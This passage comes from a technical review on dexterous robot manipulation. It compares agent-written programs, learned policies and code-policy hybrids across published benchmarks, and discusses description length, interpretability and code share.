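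In simulation, by contrast, Ruan and colleagues found that frozen programs did better than online agents within the normal step limit. On Bench2Dex with both kinds of layout change, their programs succeeded in 61.5% of episodes, while an online agent using the same model succeeded in 25.6%. The agent matched the programs only with ten times as many steps, and it then used 33.7 million tokens per episode. The difference was small on DexJoCo, where the programs succeeded in 81.0% of episodes and the agent in 78.2%. With ten times the steps, the agent did better than the programs there, at 87.3%.

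The step limit probably explains much of this disagreement. Jia and colleagues allowed up to two hours per trial, so their agent could try again after a mistake.

Preparation time also differed. Jia and colleagues' figures imply about an hour of programming and refinement for the simpler ASPIRE assembly program and four and a half hours for the pyramid. Ruan and colleagues' agents typically spent more than 30 agent-hours on a task. Longer preparation might have made the ASPIRE programs more reliable on the real robot, but nobody tested this.

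An online agent writes code, but a language model, which is a neural network, makes the decisions while the robot works, so a rule that allowed only programs would exclude the agent. Its success on real assembly therefore suggests that frozen programs still perform somewhat worse on that task, at least after a few hours of development.

### Force feedback written as code

Ruan and colleagues' programs had to infer force from lagging joints. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FORCA*, gave a coding agent a real arm with a simple gripper and a wrist sensor that measures force and torque. The agent, which uses Claude Fable 5, writes a program, runs it, studies the recorded forces and images, and revises the code. The finished program is frozen and can adjust the arm's motion 100 times a second.

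The core of a program that peels a cucumber could look like this (the names and numbers are illustrative):

```python
force = read_pressing_force()              # newtons
press_speed = 0.002 * (6.0 - force)        # too light: press harder
if force < 1.0:
    forward_speed = 0.0                    # contact lost: wait
else:
    forward_speed = 0.02                   # metres per second
```

The agent added the rule about waiting after it noticed that strips of skin remained where the blade had lost contact.

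Tan and colleagues compared the system with a version of the same agent that had no force data. Each of these results comes from ten trials with finished programs:

| Measure | Without force data | With force data |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent drawer opened | 40% | 100% |
| Door opened by its handle | 10% | 100% |
| Mark wiped off a vase on a table | 73% | 99% |
| Mark wiped off a vase that a person moves | 21% | 93% |
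| Length of cucumber strip peeled | 37.4% | 81.1% |
| Peeling time without contact | 40.6% | 2.2% |

The moving vase is the most informative case. The agent developed both wiping programs on a stationary vase. Without force data, it tuned the eraser's path to the vase's original position, so the path was wrong once the vase moved. The program with force data could follow the surface without further changes.

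These results show that the interface has a large effect on performance. The same language model, using the same basic skills, wrote much better contact programs when it had a suitable sensor. The results also weaken the general claim that coding agents write poor programs for sustained contact, since a simple feedback rule can be enough when one tool presses on one surface.

A wrist sensor is less useful for a multi-fingered hand because it measures the combined force on the hand but not where each contact is or how the fingers share the load. A program would need that information to stop a frying pan from rotating in the hand, for example.

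Contact programs can also become specific to one object. Opening the door took 17 attempts, and several revisions relied on measurements of that door. The latch released when the handle had turned 61 to 65 degrees, and the handle reached its end stop beyond 74.5 degrees. In one attempt, the program treated resistance at 49.7 degrees as the end stop and pulled while the door was still latched. The agent then added a rule to ignore any apparent stop before 65 degrees. That rule would fail on a door whose handle turns only 45 degrees.

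The agent can revise the program. It needed 13 attempts to develop the first program for knocking a light cube into a target area, but an average of only two revisions when the object or surface later changed. Each revision took about five minutes, including the robot's motion.

Programs can also handle contact without fixed thresholds. *RAPID* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes programs for pushing, flipping and pivoting objects that a robot can't simply pick up. A coding agent writes a cost function for each action, such as flipping a box by a certain angle against a wall. In each new scene, an optimiser tries many motions in a reconstructed simulation and chooses the one with the lowest cost. The code specifies the desired effect and leaves the details of contact to the simulator, much as MPC does. The method assumes slow motion and rigid objects, so it avoids the fast changes that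 make slip difficult.

### Learned policies on real contact-rich tasks

Learned policies can use touch without anyone specifying a threshold. *ME-Dex 1.0*, from the carmaker Li Auto, trains one network to predict future images and touch signals together with the robot's next actions. Predicting how contact will develop is meant to help the network choose better actions. *ME-Dex 1.0* reports that the network could carry out manipulation tasks on a real gripper with a touch sensor and on real dexterous hands.

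*Dex-X* (2026) describes policies for a Sharpa Wave hand, from the same product line as the hands Ruan and colleagues used. The researchers train the policies with deep RL in 4,096 parallel simulations, then run them on the real robot at 30 commands a second. The tasks include inserting a peg, passing an object between hands and rotating an object within one hand.

Programs have also performed some precise contact tasks on real robots. Huang and colleagues report that their agent learned without human demonstrations to insert pegs with 0.1 mm of clearance and to wipe away a stain with a wet towel. Their programs, like those of Tan and colleagues, can use force measurements to correct a motion after contact.

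The real-robot results don't show how much performance is lost by using programs, because programs and learned policies were tested on different tasks. Tan and colleagues compared their programs only with programs that lacked force data, and Jia and colleagues compared their agent only with other coding-agent systems. Ruan and colleagues didn't run a learned policy on their real robot hands. A fair test would give a program and a learned policy the same hand and touch sensors, then count successes, drops and excessive forces over many trials of a task such as pouring from hand to hand.

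## Do dexterous skills have short program descriptions?

For most dexterous skills, nobody knows how short an adequate program could be, and even a fair test on real hands would compare only the programs people have found so far. At least one skill has a very short program. A soft robotic hand can turn a cube repeatedly, without any sensors, by following a fixed sequence of 13 postures. Turning an object to any requested orientation in a rigid hand is harder, and the best-known results come from neural networks.

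### An exact version of the question

The length of the shortest program depends on the hand, the task, the programming language, the required success rate and the functions that the program may call. With the hand, task and language fixed, the description length of a skill is

$$D(s \mid L) = \min\{\,|p| : p \text{ succeeds at a rate of at least } s \text{ using library } L\,\}$$

where |p| is the length of program p in bits and L is the library of primitives.

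This question adapts Kolmogorov complexity, an idea from mathematics. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) defines K(x) as the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x and halts, and K(x|y) as the length of the shortest program that does so given y as input. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny K, while a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself. Describing a skill allows more freedom than describing a string, because any policy that reaches the target success rate counts. The shortest program may therefore move the fingers quite differently from the trained network.

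Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string. But that constant can be as large as the length of an interpreter for the other language, which may be longer than an entire robot program.

The required success rate matters a lot for repeated actions. A hand that succeeds at each turn of a cube 95% of the time has about an even chance of completing 13 turns in a row, compared with 69 turns at a 99% success rate. Raising the rate from 95% to 99% may require many extra rules.

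### What a library hides

The call `vla("grasp cube")` has 17 characters, but it runs a network with billions of weights. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up six gigabytes. If π is the complete policy, including everything it calls, then

$$K(\pi) \le K(L) + K(\pi \mid L) + c$$

where c is a small allowance for joining the parts. Suppose a complete policy needs at least a million bits and the program that calls the library has only 1,000. The library must then contain nearly all of the other 999,000. A richer library shortens the program by moving the complexity somewhere else.

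This can still be worthwhile because many programs can share one library. If 100 programs share this one, it adds an average of only about 10,000 bits per program.

### The simulator, the script and the seed

One objection is that every network trained in simulation already has a short description. Anyone with the simulator, the training script and the random seed can rebuild the network exactly, as long as training is deterministic. Finzi and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle about AlphaZero, a game-playing system whose trained networks are large even though it learned from the rules of the game and a simple algorithm, with no human data.

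Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used this trick in practice. They evolved Atari-playing networks with more than four million weights by repeatedly adding random noise to the weights and keeping the best networks. Each change has the form

$$\theta_n = \theta_{n-1} + \sigma\,\varepsilon(\tau_n)$$

where θ is the full set of weights, σ sets the size of the change and ε(τ) is noise that a computer generates from the seed τ. The list of seeds is therefore enough to rebuild the network. It takes up only thousands of bytes, about 10,000 times less than the weights. The method works only for networks that people evolved in this way.

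Nobody could read such a list and predict how the network will play, so a short description isn't necessarily readable. The objection also doesn't apply to every network. A script that rebuilds the VLA π0 would need the roughly 10,000 hours of robot data it learned from, too.

A useful measure has to limit running time, which rules out the training script. The limit must include startup, since a program could otherwise train a network before its first move. Such a limit can make the shortest program much longer. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few fixed rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict the grid by running the rules, but one with less has to learn which patterns form and how they move, which takes more information than the rules themselves. Similarly, the laws of contact are short,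 but a controller that must act within a tenth of a second may need stored shortcuts, such as which finger to move when a cube starts to slip.

The measure should also limit human effort, but a program's length in bits is a poor indicator of that. A better test might be how long a programmer takes to predict the robot's next action from the code.

### Dactyl

In-hand reorientation means turning an object within the hand without putting it down. It is a good test case because the contacts change constantly and people have built both learned and hand-written controllers for it.

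*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes OpenAI's Dactyl, which used a rigid, five-fingered Shadow hand with 24 joints to turn a block to one random target orientation after another. Motion capture located the fingertips, and either motion capture or three ordinary cameras located the block. About 12 times a second, a network with memory chose how far to move each joint. Its reward was the reduction in the angle to the target, plus 5 for reaching a target and minus 20 for dropping the block.

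OpenAI trained the policy in simulation while varying friction, masses, delays and many other properties. This randomisation raised the simulated experience the policy needed from about three years to about 100 years, which took 50 hours on 6,144 CPU cores and eight GPUs. A program that rebuilt the policy from the training script would be fairly short, but it would have to repeat all of that computation before the hand could move.

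Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. A trial ended when the hand dropped the object, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

| Test on the real hand | Median successes in a row |
|---|---|
| Block, motion capture | 13 |
| Block, cameras | 11.5 |
| Block, wrist tilt locked | 28.5 |
| Octagonal prism | 5 |
| Block, trained without randomisation | 0 |
| Block, policy network without memory | 3.5 |

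Memory probably helped the policy adapt to the block. After five seconds of simulated handling, the network's memory could be used to predict correctly in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. A program for the same task would need either a rule for estimating such properties or a way of turning the block that works without estimating them.

In 2018 Andrychowicz and colleagues described deep RL as solving real-world problems that existing non-learning methods could not. OpenAI extended the work to a Rubik's cube in 2019.

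### Thirteen postures on a soft hand

Bhatt, Sieler and colleagues (2022), in *Surprisingly Robust In-Hand Manipulation*, turned objects with no learning, no sensors and no model of the hand or object. Their hand, the RBO Hand 3, has silicone fingers that bend when air enters them. They watched their own hands rotate a cube, then copied the motion by moving the sliders of a music mixing board, each of which controlled one of the hand's 16 actuators. They saved 13 postures, and a computer replayed them with smooth transitions:

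1. The little finger rises and pushes the cube towards the middle of the hand.
2. The thumb and ring finger clamp the cube from opposite sides.
3. The ring finger curls while the thumb uncurls, which spins the cube by 90°. The same two fingers then act as walls that stop it.
4. The thumb pushes the cube flat against the ring finger, which straightens it.
5. The fingers shift the cube back to where it started, ready for the next turn.

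Each posture consists of 16 air levels, so the whole skill is 208 numbers plus the timing, or a little over 200 bytes at one byte per number. With three more skills of the same kind, the hand can bring a cube into any of its 24 orientations using roughly 530 numbers in total. Without sensors, though, the program must be given the cube's starting orientation.

The same 208 numbers worked for seven objects, including a cylinder, and for starting positions that varied by up to 3.5 cm in one direction and 4.5 cm in the other. The motion was designed to take 11 seconds, but it also worked when sped up to 0.8 seconds or slowed down to more than a minute. In one demonstration, the hand turned a Rubik's cube 140 times before it slipped out.

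The soft fingers make much of the adjustment that a controller would otherwise have to make. They bend to fit the object and stay in contact as it moves, and each posture further limits where the cube can go. Bhatt and colleagues compare this to a funnel. Relying on the fingers this way reduces precision, because the program can't put the object in an arbitrary position. The program also fails with spheres, pyramids and objects that are too large, small or heavy.

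The 140 turns don't show that this program beats Dactyl, because they come from a single demonstration of one fixed rotation, whereas Dactyl had to reach random targets and its trials stopped at 50. The hands were also completely different.

The hand is in effect part of the library, and its design took effort too. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) analyzes mathematically how a body and its surroundings can reduce the complexity a controller needs. Sieler (2023), in *Dexterous Soft Hands Linearize Feedback-Control for In-Hand Manipulation*, added simple linear feedback to a soft hand, which acquired skills within minutes. One skill still worked when up to half of the actuators it used were switched off. Hand design also matters for learned policies. In *A Reconfigurable Dual-Opposition Architecture for Single-Hand Assembly and Manipulation* (2026), learned policies kept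 a ball turning after a disturbance in 79.0% of tests on a hand with symmetrically placed fingers and in 30.6% on a LEAP hand, a common research model.

However, a simple controller isn't always enough, even in a good body. *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity* (2022) reports that simulated agents with simplified controllers were almost unable to learn a good strategy. It argues that a controller may need some complexity to make use of its body.

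### Controllers from 2025 and 2026

Model-based controllers for hands plan contacts with a physics model, as MPC does for legs and drones. *Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control for Dexterous Manipulation on a Biomimetic Tendon-Driven Hand* (2024) notes that these controllers need heavy computation and precise models. In *Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region* (2025), MPC moved a cube in an Allegro hand to within about 10 mm and 1.7° of the goal. The tests covered three chosen pairs of start and goal poses, and an optimiser first picked a suitable starting posture for the hand. Some other rotations were physically very difficult for that hand. The controller in *Minimalist Compliance Control* (2026) moved objects in a LEAP hand by an average of 3.6 cm and turned them by 27°, and could repeat this for over three cycles.

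Learned controllers have handled a wider range of tasks. The policy in *FINGR* (2026) turns the layers of a small Rubik's cube held in one hand, and the policy in *DexHOT* (2026) moves an object from one grip to another. *DexRepNet++* (2026) covers objects of many shapes. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) and *EigenDEXplore* (2026) both include repeated cube turning similar to Dactyl's. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives results for TeleDexter, which follows recorded motions of human hands.

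| Source | Task | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FINGR* | Turning one layer of a Rubik's cube | Real hand | About 99% of 300 turns |
| *Physical AI*, on TeleDexter | Seven reorientation and tool-use tasks | Sharpa Wave hand | 75.2% |
| *DexHOT* | Changing the grip on ten objects | Real hand | 61.5% of 200 attempts |
| *DexRepNet++* | Turning objects to a target | Simulation | 91.1% on familiar objects, 86.0% on new ones |
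| *EigenDEXplore* | Repeated cube turning | Simulation | 12.3 in a row on average |
| *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* | Repeated cube turning | Real Allegro hand | 2.1 in a row on average |

These rates aren't comparable across methods, because the hands, objects and definitions of success all differ. Dactyl averaged 18.8 successes in a row in 2018, but it had a more complex hand and an expensive tracking system. The results do suggest that reliability depends on how narrow the task is. *FINGR*'s policy is highly reliable at one kind of turn, and the system, which used the table to change its grip, solved all ten scrambled 2×2×2 cubes it attempted. TeleDexter needs a separate controller for each object, so its total description grows with every object added.

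None of these studies looked for the shortest program. An MPC controller can be fairly short, but it has to compute while the hand moves. It is still unknown whether a program can be both short and fast on a rigid hand.

### The price of interpretability in theory

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on learning. A learner normally chooses from a set of models H. If people accept only models they can interpret, it has to choose from a smaller set inside H. The error of the chosen model has two parts:

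- Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. Shrinking the set can't reduce it.
- Estimation error is the extra error that arises because the learner has limited data and may not pick the best model. Shrinking the set often reduces it.

Suppose the best network would make mistakes on 2% of cases and the best small tree on 5%. With little data, the trained network might make mistakes on 10% and the trained tree on 7%, so the tree would be more accurate. With unlimited data, they would reach 2% and 5%, and the restriction to small trees would add three percentage points of error. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible.

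They also give an example of a search gap without a representation gap, where a readable rule exists but is hard to find. The rule has the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions that must all hold. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are up to 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, ways to write such a rule. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can always learn a good rule in this form. However, an efficient algorithm can learn an equivalent rule written as a long list of conditions, chosen from (2 × 20)³ = 64,000 candidates.

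Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, define the price as a curve that gives the best accuracy possible at each level of interpretability. They measure interpretability by how a person could build up the model in small steps, and they prefer models whose early steps already make sense. In one example, a formula predicts a child's age from height and weight:

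$$\text{age} = 2.12 \times \text{height} - 0.94 \times \text{weight}$$

The inputs are standardised. A reader who starts with the height term has a rough but sensible model, with an error of 1.13. Starting with the weight term instead gives a model in which heavier children are younger, with an error of 4.74. Both orders end with the same formula and an error of 0.25. Programs of equal length can likewise differ in how easy they are to follow.

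Neither framework estimates the performance loss for any robot skill. Both concern predictions from fixed data, where a mistake doesn't change the next case, whereas a hand that pushes a cube the wrong way must then deal with the cube's new position. The loss also depends on which models people count as interpretable. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off arises when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones. Nobody has established that this condition holds for dexterous hands.

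### What would show that no short program exists

We can't prove that a skill has no short program, except by ruling out very short ones. Suppose someone proved that any program that reliably turns a cube in a certain simulator needs at least a million bits. If a network succeeds in that simulator, no short program can print its weights, because adding a few lines to run the network would make a short program for the skill. The proof would therefore also show that this particular list of weights has a high Kolmogorov complexity. But by Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, any formal system has a limit above which it can't prove such a statement about any specific string. According to Finzi and colleagues, the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

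If each program's running time were limited, a computer could in principle test every program up to a given length. But there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits. A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, less than the soft hand's 208 numbers take up.

Proofs are more practical for narrow classes of programs. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* introduced an exact method that finds the best tree of a given size on small problems, where trees only three levels deep were often close to optimal. *SPOT* (2025) speeds up this kind of search by ruling out whole groups of trees at once. If the best tree of a given size scores well below a network, no tree of that size can match the network. But *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) notes that finding the best tree policy is computationally hard even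 for a single decision, and a hand makes many decisions a second from dozens of readings. A limit proved for trees also need not apply to other programs. The torque that needed 10¹⁷ boxes in a tree with fixed actions needed only 17 weights in a formula.

Good experiments could show that a skill probably has no short program, though they wouldn't prove it. Researchers could run several strong searches at each program length, with the same sensors and primitives as the network, and keep increasing the search budget. They would also need to test the searches on similar tasks designed to have a short program, which is hidden from the searches. If the searches reliably found these programs, but their performance on the real task levelled off far below the network's, that would be fairly strong evidence against a short program for the real task.

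A skill that depends on many unrelated facts may well also have no short program. Fewer than one in 1,000 random strings can be shortened by ten bits or more, so a program that must store the weight and friction of 10,000 unrelated objects will be about as long as a list of those values. But a program that measures each object by touch might not need the list.

A failed search alone proves little. *House of Dextra* (2025) tried to rotate a cube in a LEAP hand with controllers that sample possible motions and choose the best, but no attempt kept the cube up for more than three seconds. Yet *Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control for Dexterous Manipulation on a Biomimetic Tendon-Driven Hand* cites earlier work in which the same general kind of controller rotated a cube in simulation. The failed attempts considered only 40 sampled motions at a time, and the hands and settings may have differed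 too. The 13 postures for the soft hand didn't come from a systematic search. Bhatt and colleagues expected the recorded motion to fail when they first replayed it without watching and correcting the hand.

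## How much do hybrids of code and learned policies recover?

A designer who can't program part of a task well can leave that part to a learned policy and write the rest as code. In the largest study, which ran mainly in simulation, adding code to a learned policy raised average success on a whole benchmark by up to 42.8 percentage points. The gains came mostly on tasks that need memory or reasoning or that differ from what the policy was trained on, and the code added almost nothing on familiar tasks. Giving finished programs a learned policy to call raised their success by 7 to 15 points in three tests. Nobody seems to have measured how much combining the two helps on the dexterous tasks where programs do worst.

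### Ways to combine code and a network

In most recent hybrids, code calls a learned policy for some of the motion. Lai and colleagues print an example by Gemini 3.8 Flash, for a task in which the robot must insert a peg in the way a video shows. The full program has 261 lines, and its core works roughly like this:

```python
if phase == "PICK":
    run_policy(f"pick up the peg by the {end} end at {point}", steps=110)
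    tries += 1
    if holding() or tries == 2:
        phase = "INSERT"
elif phase == "INSERT":
    run_policy(f"insert the peg from the {side} side at {box}", steps=180)
```

A reader can see which end of the peg the robot should hold and when it will try again. The policy's weights determine how the arm and fingers move during those steps.

Another arrangement, residual learning, adds a learned correction to a program's output. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, write the combined policy as

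$$\pi_\theta(s) = \pi(s) + f_\theta(s)$$

where π is the original controller and f is a network with weights θ. They set the network's last layer to zero, so the robot starts out doing exactly what the controller commands. The controller doesn't depend on θ, so deep RL can train the correction even if the controller is full of if-statements. In one simulated task, a program designed for a high-friction block pushed a slippery one off the table. After a million simulator steps, the correction had solved the problem, while a network trained from scratch for as long never touched the block.

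*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) reports a similar gain on a real robot that had to insert a block between two others. When those two blocks were slightly out of place, a hand-written controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the same controller with a learned correction succeeded in 15.

The program still shows the intended motion, but the correction can change any command. Some systems limit the size of the correction, according to *Res-HIL* (2026). With a limit of 2 mm per step, a reader can predict each command to within 2 mm. But if each command moves the gripper relative to its current position, 100 corrections of 2 mm in the same direction add up to 20 cm. *Res-HIL* also describes several newer systems that correct a neural policy instead of a program, so they have no readable controller.

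A program can also monitor a learned policy and override it. *ROBOARCHITECT* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes code that compares the gripper's commanded and actual movement. If the arm stays jammed against an object, the code lifts the arm clear and returns control to the policy. People can read the conditions for an override in the code, but they cannot read what the policy will do the rest of the time. Overrides can also cause failures. One version of the code took over after the policy had opened a drawer, and pushed the drawer shut.

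Other hybrids divide the work differently. In actor-critic MPC, a network sets the weights in a racing drone's cost function. In Deep Tracking Control, a planner chooses footholds and a network moves the robot's legs to reach them.

### The study of 470,000 episodes

The largest comparison is the November 2026 study by Lai and colleagues from Google and several universities. It covers more than 470,000 simulated episodes on eight benchmarks with 267 tasks, using six language models and 15 learned policies.

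For each task, a language model wrote Python code that could call the learned policy, perception networks and motion primitives. The model then revised the code over eight rounds, usually on ten practice episodes, and kept a revision only if it solved more of them. The finished code ran on new episodes without calling a language model. These are the results with Claude Opus 5.5 as the programmer:

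| Benchmark | What it tests | Learned policy alone | With code | Steps decided by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLABench | Language and common sense | 25.5% | 68.3% | not reported |
| RoboMME | Memory | 50.0% | 89.7% | 99.9% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Changed objects, wording, positions and tasks | 58.6% | 95.4% | 47.5% |
| SimplerEnv | Two types of robot | 57.5% | 82.5% | 53.2% |
| RoboCasa365, mobile base | Kitchen tasks | 6.2% | 28.8% | 49.8% |
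| RoboDojo | Five kinds of two-armed skill | 9.6% | 28.1% | not reported |
| RoboCasa365, fixed base | Kitchen tasks | 29.1% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two-armed tasks | 76.6% | 83.3% | 16.1% |
| LIBERO, standard | Familiar tasks | 97.2% | 96.1% | 0.7% |

The last column gives the share of control steps in which the learned policy was not in charge. (An earlier version of the system scored 88.6% on RoboTwin, but the step counts come from the later one.)

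Code helps with memory because it can store what has happened in a variable. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, point out that a VLA outputs only actions and a signal to stop. If the VLA closes an oven with one ingredient still outside, its output doesn't show the mistake. On standard LIBERO, where the policy rarely fails, the code hands control to the policy. Success drops slightly there, which could be chance.

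Some of the largest gains came from replacing the learned policy. On RoboMME, Opus's code hardly used the learned policy, so 89.7% is in effect the score of a program with perception networks. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks with changed positions or instructions, average success rose from about 26% to about 98%, and the code used motion primitives in 57 of the 64 tasks. Access to a learned policy can also make a program worse. Before any revision, Opus's programs for such tasks succeeded 56.9% of the time with primitives alone and 48.4% when they could also call π0.5.

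The comparison favours the code in several ways. The language models had practised writing code for the changed LIBERO-PRO tasks, while π0.5 had trained only on the originals. During practice, the models usually also received diagnostic reports from the simulator. Without these reports, average success fell from 76.4% to 70.8% in one test. On most benchmarks, the code could also use a depth camera, while the learned policies received only colour images. When Lai and colleagues replaced the camera's depth with estimates from a single image, Opus's lead over the learned policy on 14 RoboMME tasks shrank from 40 points to 14.

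Code also adds less when the policy is already good at the benchmark. On RoboCasa365, finished code raised the score of a much stronger policy, Awomo-0.5I, only from 64.4% to 65.6%. Success reached 77.3% when a language model could step in after a failure, which it did in about half of the episodes. Most of the gain over the policy alone therefore came from another neural network making decisions while the robot worked.

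The hardware tests provide little evidence about motion. Lai and colleagues gave a real two-armed robot two tasks: remembering which of two bins held an object, and scooping beans as many times as a light had blinked. Most tests replayed recordings. The code made the right decision in at least 99.3% of replays with altered images, wording or timing. The team also ran the bean task live but reported no physical success rate.

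### What a program gains from a learned policy

In other tests, Lai and colleagues had language models develop code with and without a learned policy to call:

| Tasks | Without a learned policy | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Eight RoboTwin tasks | 74.4% | 81.7% |
| The same tasks with random clutter, lighting and table heights | 45.2% | 59.8% |
| Ten RoboDojo tasks | 24.4% | 34.2% |

These figures come closest to measuring how much of the lost performance a hybrid recovers. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the weakest of the three main models at programming, had the largest gain on the standard RoboTwin tasks, 28.7 points. A learned policy can evidently make up for poor code as well as for limits on what code can do.

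Calling a learned policy from code can also partly make up for poor sensing. When depth was estimated from one image, the success rate of programs that used only primitives fell from 78.1% to 48.3%, while the rate for code that called a learned policy fell from 76.4% to 66.9%. The learned policy uses new colour images as the arm moves, so it can correct small errors that would make a primitive miss.

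However, the two groups of programs did different tasks, which exaggerates the benefit. The learned policy reduced the loss by 20 points overall, but by only 10 within the LIBERO benchmarks and 6 within RoboMME, where the difference could be due to chance.

The obvious next step is to test hybrids on dexterous hands. Ruan and colleagues suggest having their programs call learned controllers for the contact phases, which might help with the frying pan and pouring tasks. They haven't tried it yet, and Wu and colleagues also leave in-hand manipulation to future work.

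### Rule lists, behaviour trees and planning languages

Lai and colleagues also measured what happens when a language model must write in a restricted form. They compared free-form Python with five templates: ordered condition-action rules, behaviour trees, the planning language PDDL, a list of stages defined by key points on objects, and a coroutine, which issues one action at a time. All the programs were first drafts without revision, and they could call the learned policy if the benchmark had one. The main comparison made 23 pairings of a template and a group of tasks for each model:

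| Language model | Average change from free-form Python | Significant gains | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +7.6 points | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −5.9 points | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −3.0 points | 1 | 5 |

On standard LIBERO, Flash's free-form programs succeeded 48.1% of the time, although a one-line program that handed the whole task to π0.5 would have scored about 97%. Giving Flash a template raised its score by up to 33.8 points. Python can express anything these templates can, so the gains must come from a better search for programs.

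The losses of the stronger models are harder to explain. On LIBERO-PRO tasks with changed instructions, the templates lowered Opus's scores by 9.4 to 21.9 points. They may have ruled out useful programs, or Opus may have had less practice with templates. The changes also varied widely, and the median across all individual programs was zero. Revision might remove some of the losses. Eight rounds raised the scores of free-form programs on the LIBERO benchmarks from 50.3% to 91.7%, but Lai and colleagues did not report the same test for the templates.

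*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) tested a restricted program form while letting the model revise its programs. Programs by the small model Qwen3.6-27B scored 35.0% when it could write freely and 18.1% when it had to write a state machine. But during development the model ran its free-form programs 61 times and its state machines only 5 times, so too little testing may explain much of the difference.

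### RHO and RoboArchitect

RHO, published in June 2026, develops programs that use networks for perception and proposing grasps, but no VLA. A coding agent edits a whole folder of code, tests it in simulation and keeps a collection of versions that do well on different tasks. On the seven CaP-X tasks, the best finished program succeeded in 70.0% of 700 trials. Fu and colleagues' earlier agent reached 68.3% with up to 66 language-model calls per trial, and 24% with a single attempt and no feedback.

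RHO's lead over the agent comes from one task, passing an object between two arms, in which its program succeeded in 86 of 100 trials and the agent in 20. On the other six tasks, the program averaged 67% and the agent 76%. The search for the program took 200 rounds and cost $2,821. A single long session with the same coding agent had produced a program that scored only 30%.

On LIBERO-PRO, the RHO program succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 trials after practising only on the unmodified tasks. The agent of Fu and colleagues averaged 18.2%, and π0.5 averaged 12.8%. LIBERO-PRO is harder than the test on which Lai and colleagues' code scored above 95%, so the difference between that score and RHO's can't be attributed to adding a VLA.

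RoboArchitect, published in October 2026, starts with a learned policy and has Claude Opus 5 write and revise the code around it for at most five rounds. Across ten combinations of policy and benchmark, average success rose from 9.7% to 43.3% in new scenes and from 12.7% to 40.2% on new tasks. Developing the code took less than six hours of the model's time and cost under $150 on average.

Wu and colleagues also compared the code with fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a policy. They used X-VLA, a policy with only general robot training, on two benchmarks:

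| Held-out test | X-VLA alone | With code | Fine-tuned X-VLA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLABench, new scenes | 7.3% | 52.6% | 35.2% |
| VLABench, new tasks | 1.2% | 72.5% | 32.1% |
| SimplerEnv WidowX, new scenes | 0.0% | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| SimplerEnv WidowX, new tasks | 0.0% | 66.7% | 87.5% |

The VLABench scores include partial credit for progress. On both benchmarks, the code used its own perception and motion instead of X-VLA. On WidowX, X-VLA had commanded an open gripper at every step, so it could not have picked anything up. The table is therefore better evidence for programs than for hybrids.

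Wu and colleagues started from fine-tuned policies and developed one set of code for four benchmarks. The code mostly monitored the policies and overrode them when they were failing. Average success on the standard test episodes rose only from 45.9% to 47.0%. All their tests were in simulation.

### What stays readable

A hybrid's code explains less of its behaviour as the learned policy takes over more of the motion. On standard LIBERO, Opus's code determined fewer than 1 in 100 steps, so a person could understand every line and still know almost nothing about how the arm would move.

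Even the instructions that the code sends to the policy can mislead someone reading the code. Gao and colleagues trained one VLA on LIBERO with instructions and another without them. The first succeeded in 96.2% of trials, and the second still succeeded in 92.3% because the scene alone usually reveals the task. In a separate demonstration, π0.5 put a can of alphabet soup in a basket even when the instruction was blank. The instruction in a line such as `run_policy("pick up the soup")` may therefore match what the robot does without causing it.

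Researchers who build hybrid prediction models already report how much of the work the readable part does. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) defines transparency as the percentage of cases that the interpretable model handles, and *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) uses this share to plot transparency against accuracy. For a robot, the equivalent is

$$\text{code share} = \frac{\text{control steps decided by code}}{\text{all control steps}}$$

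Every study of a hybrid could report this number beside its success rate, as in the table of Lai and colleagues' results above. A monitoring program would get credit only for the steps in which it overrode the network.

The code share counts every step equally, regardless of its importance. If code moves the arm for 180 steps and a learned policy performs the grasp in 20, the share is 90%, even though the grasp may decide whether the task succeeds. The measure also fails for learned corrections. In *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024), for example, a network adjusts the base policy's output at every control step, so no step belongs to one part alone. For such systems, researchers could report the average and largest correction as a percentage of the original command.

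The success rate of the best code found without the learned policy is also useful, because the share of steps the policy controls can overstate how much the code depends on it. On RoboTwin, the policy controlled 87% of the steps in code by the three main language models. But on the eight tasks where Lai and colleagues tested code developed without the policy, success was only 7 points lower.

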